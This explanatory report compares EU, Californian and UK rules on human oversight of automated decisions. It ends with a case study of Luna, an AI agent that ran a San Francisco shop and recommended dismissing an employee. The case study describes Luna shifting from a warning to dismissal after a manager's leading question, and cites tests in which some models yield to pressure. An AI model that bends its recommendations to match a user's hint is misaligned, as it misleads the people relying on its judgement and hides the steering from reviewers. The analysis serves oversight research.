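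The recruiter's power to override also depends on which applicants the tool shows. If it has removed 300 of 340 applications, the recruiter can interview the applicant ranked thirtieth but not one whose name never appears. Article 14 does not expressly require the system to show the applicants it removed, or any other alternatives. Items (a) and (c) might sometimes imply such a requirement, because it is hard to understand a filter's limits without seeing some of what it filters out, but a provider could reasonably read the text differently.

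### What the employer must do

Article 26 sets the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them.

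The reference to "support" could be the most useful part of the article for a manager with two hundred approvals to clear in a morning, if support includes enough time. The Act doesn't say whether it does, sets no maximum caseload, and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system's operation and follow its performance after sale. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

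These logs may fall well short of the audit trail described earlier. They record what the system did, but Article 12 lists what they must contain only for remote biometric identification, and it doesn't expressly require a record of the manager's final choice or the reason for it. An employer that keeps logs only for the six-month minimum may have deleted those from a January rejection by the time the applicant complains in September. By comparison, the families suing UnitedHealth obtained an order for documents going back more than eight years.

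Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision, not the manager, a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III systems, but only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights.

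The decision doesn't have to be solely automated. This could help someone like the fourth Uber driver, who lost the claim to an explanation of the algorithm because a human had held one interview. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A company that takes this seriously would need its managers to know the main reasons for a decision before they approve it, which might also improve the information on their screens.

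It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 isn't in the postponed part of the Act, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

### Protection for people who override

The AI Act gives overseers authority but does not specifically protect them if they use it. It extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, but rejecting a recommendation that a manager wanted accepted is not the same as reporting a breach.

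The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. *From gig to guarantee*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that the staff who oversee a platform's automated systems must have proper training and the authority to override automated decisions. The Directive also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing this job. Platforms must review the systems' effects on workers at least every two years.

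The Directive also requires humans to take or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions, as Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* notes. A human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and is entitled to written reasons for the most serious decisions.

If a rule like this had applied to the American insurer's case managers, anyone disciplined for departing from the forecast would have had a specific legal claim. Some claims would still have been hard to prove, because an employer can say that it dismissed someone for slow paperwork. One former case manager said she was fired for both reasons.

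Member states must implement the Platform Work Directive through their own laws by 2 December 2026, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*. In May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026), the German government was still drafting its law and didn't plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. CMS reported in an undated guide that Hungary had taken no steps to implement the directive. If a country misses the deadline, a reviewer at a private platform may have to wait for the national law before relying on the directive's protection, because employees generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private employer.

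Other employers' staff have no equivalent protection. But the AI Act allows member states to pass laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, so a country could extend the protection to every overseer.

### The Californian and British tests

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, approaches the question from the other direction. Its rules on automated decision-making technology define what counts as human involvement, and a business whose decisions meet the definition avoids the rules. The person must

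1. know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision,
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

All three conditions must hold. A recruiter who understands a score and is allowed to depart from it, but approves it without opening the application, fails the second. This condition makes the test more concrete than the word "solely" in Article 22, because it specifies something the reviewer must do in each case. The test doesn't set a minimum review time or require a record, so a business may find it as hard as Uber did to prove that the review took place.

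The rules cover significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business that uses the technology for these decisions without human involvement must notify people, explain on request how the technology works and how it was used in their case, and in many situations let them opt out. One way to avoid offering the opt-out is to provide an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part that covers it.

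An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a score that serves as a key factor. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Most decision support systems therefore fall outside the rules if a person does the three things above, even when their recommendations strongly influence that person.

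The UK changed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Among other things, an organisation judging this must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

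The Act also now lets organisations take most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and have a human intervene. A British company therefore has less to gain than before from claiming that a person made the decision. The tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

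The statute doesn't define "meaningful", so the detail has to come from the regulator's advice. The ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, written before the change, says reviewers should play an active part and not make a "token gesture". They should weigh each recommendation, consider all the available input data and other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. This is close to the Californian test, but it is guidance, and a court could interpret the new wording differently.

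### How the laws compare

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Platform Work Directive | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | No express duty to show them | No express duty | No express duty, but the reviewer must consider other relevant information | No express duty |
| Explanation | Overseers must be able to interpret the output. Affected people can ask for reasons | Workers can ask for reasons | Reviewers must know how to interpret the output. Affected people can ask how the technology was used | Affected people must get information about solely automated decisions |
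| Authority to override | Required | Required | Required for human involvement to count | Expected in guidance |
| Protection for those who override | None specific | Against dismissal and discipline | None specific | None specific |
| Records | Automatic logs for at least six months | Written reasons for the most serious decisions | Four years for employers' automated-decision data, under separate employment rules | No specific log of decisions |

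None of these four laws expressly requires a system to show the alternatives to the person overseeing it. California's rule on what a reviewer must consider comes closest. In hiring, the other applicants' files are arguably relevant to whether the recommended applicant should get the job, so a reviewer might have to look at some of them. But the rule doesn't specify what the software must display.

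The omission is understandable because most of these laws exist to protect the person being judged, and a loan application may have only two possible outcomes. Alternatives matter more when a manager has to choose among many people, suppliers or plans. A legal duty to show them would also be hard to draft, since showing every option could overwhelm the manager and showing only a few would let the provider choose which ones the manager sees.

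### Green's objection

All these laws are based on the assumption that a suitable person with the right legal powers can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green of the University of Michigan disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies from several countries and found three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, stressing that officials keep their discretion, and requiring human input to be meaningful.

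Green first cites studies showing that people follow bad recommendations, override good ones and let their own biases affect which ones they reject. Neither explanations nor training has reliably fixed this. Green's second argument is that when governments rely on oversight anyway, the presence of a person makes a faulty or controversial tool seem acceptable. When the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result, even though they chose the tool and the official never had a realistic chance of catching the error.

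Some practitioners also think human oversight gives false reassurance. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," says Walter, a specialist quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a later study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports Green's first argument. In its experiment, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The participants came from the professions that the AI Act expects to do the overseeing, so the usual doubt about online experiments with novices applies less.

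Green wants to shift the main burden of oversight from individual officials to institutions, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. It would then have to open that justification to public review and get it approved through a democratic process before adopting the tool. The agency couldn't cite the presence of officials as a reason to adopt the tool unless someone had shown that they catch its errors.

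Green's worry about legitimising a bad tool applies most directly in California, because a human reviewer there takes the decision outside the rules on automated decisions. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system still has to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, whoever supervises it. But Article 14 relies on human oversight to address the risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements. These probably include errors that designers failed to foresee, which overseers may find the hardest to spot.

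### Replies to Green

The evidence seems too mixed to conclude that people can't oversee algorithms. Nine in ten of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But the loan evaluators improved on a very accurate one, and Allegheny's call screeners investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low. It is much safer to say that nobody should assume people can oversee algorithms, and Green's proposal requires only this weaker claim.

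Sterz and colleagues, whose conditions for effective oversight appeared at the start, offer one reply. If oversight fails because people lack information, power, attention or motivation, an organisation can try to supply what is missing.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A human can also give reasons, treat someone with dignity, take responsibility or slow a process down. An official who never improves the accuracy of a benefits system may still be worth having if claimants can explain their situation to a person. But the three scholars don't think adding a person is enough. They want lawmakers to say which of these roles the person should perform, and then regulate the human and the machine as one system.

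Institutional review can also fail. Boston's School Committee unanimously approved the new start times, and the superintendent withdrew them within weeks. A committee that approves a tool in advance also can't know about Dolores Millam's broken leg. Someone has to be able to act on such a fact when the case arises, so Green's review would have to supplement individual overrides rather than replace them.

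### Testing oversight before deployment

Green's first stage requires evidence. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between two ways to collect it. A checklist is cheap, but oversight that doesn't work may pass it. An experiment with the people who will do the overseeing is more informative, but it takes time and money, and the result may not apply in another workplace.

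Human reviewers can catch most of a system's errors and still make its results worse overall. Suppose a benefits agency's software is right in 95% of yes-or-no decisions, and staff catch 60% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, they correct 30 of the 50 mistakes. If they also reject more than 30 of the 950 correct recommendations, or about 3.2%, they introduce more errors than they fix.

The test therefore has to include many correct recommendations as well as planted errors. If staff see 30 correct recommendations and reject none, their true rate of wrong rejections could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 3.2%, the agency would need about 95 correct recommendations with no rejections. It would also have to give staff their normal caseload during the test, because people with ten minutes per file may catch errors they would miss in one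 minute.

The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, but it doesn't expressly say that the test must include the people who will oversee them. Providers also usually can't recreate each customer's workload and targets. A deployer could test the system together with its overseers before relying on it, and would have to decide when to repeat the test. Langer and colleagues consider the timing an open question, since a software update or a change in the cases can make an earlier result out of date.

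## The AI store manager that recommended a dismissal

Testing reviewers with planted errors assumes the software makes a recommendation and people then judge it. In a San Francisco shop in 2026, the people who reviewed an AI's recommendation to dismiss an employee had also helped produce it.

Luna is an AI agent, meaning software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions as well as give answers. It is built on Anthropic's Claude and manages Andon Market, which sells books, candles and prints. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), the start-up Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff after phone interviews. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement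 alone.

### From a lost handbook to a dismissal

Luna wrote an employee handbook before the shop opened. Under the handbook, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the third late arrival would have come around the fourth shift. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 and let the rest pass. On one shift, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

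Luna failed to apply the rule because it had lost track of the handbook. A language model works from the text it receives, so an agent that runs for months needs other software to store its notes and retrieve the relevant ones. A rule that the software doesn't retrieve has no effect on the agent's answer.

Corbeels (2026), in *AI-Informed Dismissal*, describes what happened next, drawing on reports of the shop's logs:

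1. A member of Andon Labs' staff told Luna to search its records and reassess the situation.
2. Luna recommended a formal warning.
3. A human manager described earlier offline conversations about the employee's performance and asked whether the employee was still a good fit.
4. Luna recommended dismissal.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna recommended dismissing the employee in a conversation, so a person had to do it.

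### Where the accounts differ

Andon Labs published its own account on 14 August, calling this the first time, to its knowledge, that "an AI boss has fired a human employee". It acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act and that Luna "needed a nudge from us". The Star and *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) both quote the company's post without mentioning that Luna first recommended a warning. Accounts based on the logs, including Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, do mention it.

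| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| How long did Luna let the lateness continue? | Weeks, according to The Star | Months, according to Barmann and The Next Web |
| Which model was Luna using? | Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Star and TechFeed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Next Web |
| What did Luna recommend after the reminder? | A formal warning, then dismissal, according to Corbeels | Dismissal, according to The Next Web |
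| What did the human manager tell Luna? | That offline conversations had taken place, according to Corbeels | That the employee had already received warnings, according to Scottish Legal News |

The difference in the last row could decide whether the dismissal followed the handbook. If the employee had already received a formal written warning, dismissal was the next step. If a supervisor had only talked to them about lateness, the next step was the formal warning that Luna first recommended. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued "progressive warnings" and arranged extra training without taking contractual action, but it is unclear whether any of those warnings was the formal one.

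Luna also could not check what the manager said about offline conversations. In earlier cases, managers used information the software lacked to override a recommendation. Here the manager gave that kind of information to Luna, and Luna used it to support the case for dismissal.

### A question that suggests its answer

The manager's message contained new facts and a hint. Luna was right to consider the facts, since a history of warnings makes another warning less likely to work. The hint came when the manager asked whether the employee was "really the right fit", a question managers often ask when they already think the answer is no. Barmann also thought the people behind the project seemed to have led Luna to its decision.

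A leading question makes the answer less informative, even when the answer is correct. In an invented example, a manager thinks dismissal is as likely to be right as wrong. When asked neutrally, an AI recommends dismissal in 80% of cases where dismissal is right and 20% of cases where it is wrong. Its recommendation should then raise the manager's confidence from 50% to 80%. If a leading question raises those rates to 95% and 60%, the same recommendation should raise the manager's confidence only to about 61%. The two recommendations could have identical wording, so the manager can't tell from the text how much weight to give them.

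Without the hint, Luna would probably have given a milder answer. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name 13 days after the shop opened, states that Luna could "technically" fire staff but would work with them first if their performance became a problem. This was a general public statement made before any lateness, so it is only weak evidence of what Luna would have recommended in this case.

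Andon Labs could separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the hint by replaying the case in four versions, with or without the earlier conversations and with a neutral or a leading question. It would need to run each version many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If recommendations to dismiss became more common when only the wording of the question changed, the wording would be responsible.

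The company replayed the scenario with other models and said that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. If the replays included the manager's messages, this agreement is little evidence that dismissal was right, since every model received the same hint. The result also means that upgrading the model could make an AI manager quicker to dismiss people. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", although he didn't think Luna had been harsher than a human boss.

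### Two options, and several more

The reports describe Luna weighing a formal warning against dismissal, after training had failed to solve the problem. A manager could have considered others:

- Ask why the employee was late, and move them to afternoon shifts if the cause was a bus timetable or childcare.
- Stop giving them shifts alone, so that a late arrival didn't keep the shop closed.
- Give a final written warning that named a date for review.
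- Show every employee the handbook and start applying it from that day.

There is some case for the last option because Luna had let eleven late arrivals pass. An employee who sees no consequences for lateness may reasonably conclude that the rule no longer applies. A co-worker told Pirate Wires that this was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity".

There was also a strong case for dismissal. The employee was late for 74% of their shifts, in a shop with very few staff. Barmann reports that they bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn its approval, and that Luna once had to tell them to "STOP" because nobody else was watching the shop. The co-worker also called them unreliable. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed them much sooner.

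But a manager should also compare the employee with the person who would replace them. Luna recommended a candidate who had missed their first scheduled interview and may have been underqualified. If that candidate was the best replacement available, moving the employee to later shifts might have been worth trying first.

### Who could have refused

Andon Labs' reviewers could have refused the recommendation. Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and that he didn't think the dismissal was either. That is a low standard for a review, because a dismissal can be legal and ethical but still a worse choice than a final warning.

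The reviewers also worked for the same company as the manager who had asked the leading question. The company's business is studying what AI managers do, so it had a reason unrelated to the employee to let Luna's recommendation stand. This doesn't show bad faith, and the reviewers may have considered the case carefully. A more independent check would have been to give the attendance record and the handbook to someone who hadn't seen the conversation and ask what they would do.

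The company's promise that no livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone also doesn't settle who decided. A person may have mostly made up their mind before asking Luna, then treated its answer as a second opinion. The decision would then have been entirely human, but it would have looked as if an AI and a human had reached it separately.

### What the logs had to contain

Outsiders know about the human steering because Andon Labs kept the conversation. If it had kept only Luna's final recommendation and the approval, the record would show an AI applying the shop's policy and people agreeing. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, comes close to this. It states that the AI fired the employee and that its decisions led to significant financial harm. The shop hasn't made a profit, but that doesn't mean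 the dismissal caused the losses.

A language model therefore requires a fuller audit trail than a supplier ranking. The record should include every message the manager typed, the documents the software retrieved and the version of the model. The two reports name different models for Luna, though both may be right if the company changed models during the summer.

The record should also include answers the manager discarded. Suppose a model recommends dismissal one time in five for a given prompt. A manager who asks it five times in separate conversations has a 67% chance of getting at least one recommendation to dismiss. If the manager files that one and deletes the others, an auditor will see a clear recommendation and no sign of the disagreement.

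Gilman (2025), in a newsletter for Fortune, describes managers who ask language models whether to dismiss someone. The newsletter quotes a warning that organisations without proper training and clear guidelines "risk unfair decisions and erosion of employee trust". Ordinary managers have no research company saving their transcripts, and if a manager uses a personal account, the employer may not know that the conversation happened.

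### Approving what an agent proposes

Luna made most of its decisions without consulting a person. In the April post, it said it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made deals with artists and changed employees' schedules without prior human approval. It asked Andon Labs for help when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy.

It soon becomes impractical to review everything an agent does. Andon Labs reports in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that, on its earlier network of vending machines, staff could check almost every customer interaction by hand but couldn't keep reading all of the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to each other. The company therefore used other language models to watch for problems. The report shows how much there is to read, but not how carefully people read the requests that reach them.

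A person with 100 minutes can spend 30 seconds on each of 200 requests, or ten minutes on each of ten. Suppose four of the 200 are seriously wrong, and a quick look catches 20% of errors while a long look catches 70%. Checking all 200 quickly catches 0.8 errors on average. Checking ten closely catches an average of 1.4 if those ten include two of the errors, but only 0.7 if they include one. Close review is therefore better only if the company is good at choosing which requests to review.

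The agent shouldn't make that choice alone, because it may not detect its own mistakes. Luna once ordered 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale. A fixed rule could send any unusually large order, and any decision about someone's pay or job, to a person.

Approval also covers only the actions that an agent proposes. For most of the employee's 23 shifts, Luna mistakenly did nothing, so there was no request for anyone to refuse. A simple counter that alerted a person after the third late arrival would have caught the problem within weeks, without a language model. The employee would then have received a formal warning early enough to change, and any later dismissal would have been easier to justify.

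### Asking for options before a recommendation

Unlike a supplier ranking, a language model can suggest moving someone to afternoon shifts even if nobody programmed that option. But it usually has to be asked for other options, and a manager who asks "should I dismiss this person?" will tend to get an answer about dismissal. The following untested sequence shows how a manager might have asked Luna instead. The manager first writes down their own view without sharing it.

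| Step | What the manager types | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List each late arrival with its date, and quote every handbook rule that applies. Say what is missing from the record. | Finds the lost rule before anyone discusses the outcome |
| 2 | A supervisor says they spoke to the employee about lateness. We have no written record. Add this and mark it as unconfirmed. | Adds private information without a hint |
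| 3 | Give five ways to respond, including no action and at least two changes to how we run shifts. Don't recommend one yet. | Brings in options beyond warning and dismissal |
| 4 | For each option, give the best evidence for and against it, and say what would have to be true for it to be the best choice. | Exposes options that are only there to fill the list |
| 5 | Which option would you choose, and which missing fact would most likely change your answer? | Gets a recommendation, and a fact to check |

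The manager then opens two new conversations with the same file. In one they say they are leaning towards a warning, and in the other towards dismissal. If the model agrees with them both times, its recommendation in step 5 deserves little weight.

Several of the experiments described earlier support parts of this sequence. People over-relied on the AI less when they answered first or waited for its advice. Exploring alternatives alongside a recommendation didn't cancel the recommendation's influence, which is a reason to ask for the options first. The simulated users in the school-scheduling study also did better over several exchanges than in one.

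The same research gives reasons not to expect too much. The word-puzzle groups that explored the evidence were no more accurate than the others, and none of these experiments involved managers asking a chatbot about an employee. In Park's tests, some models gave way to pressure far more often than others, so the two extra conversations will reveal a problem with only some models. A model that gives the same answer both times may still be wrong.

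All five options still come from one model, which may omit one that a co-worker would suggest at once. The model will also produce five options when asked for five, even if only two are realistic, and a good option listed with four weak ones works much like a single recommendation. The manager can reduce this risk by asking the employee and a colleague for suggestions before step 3. The employee is also the only person who can say why they kept arriving late.
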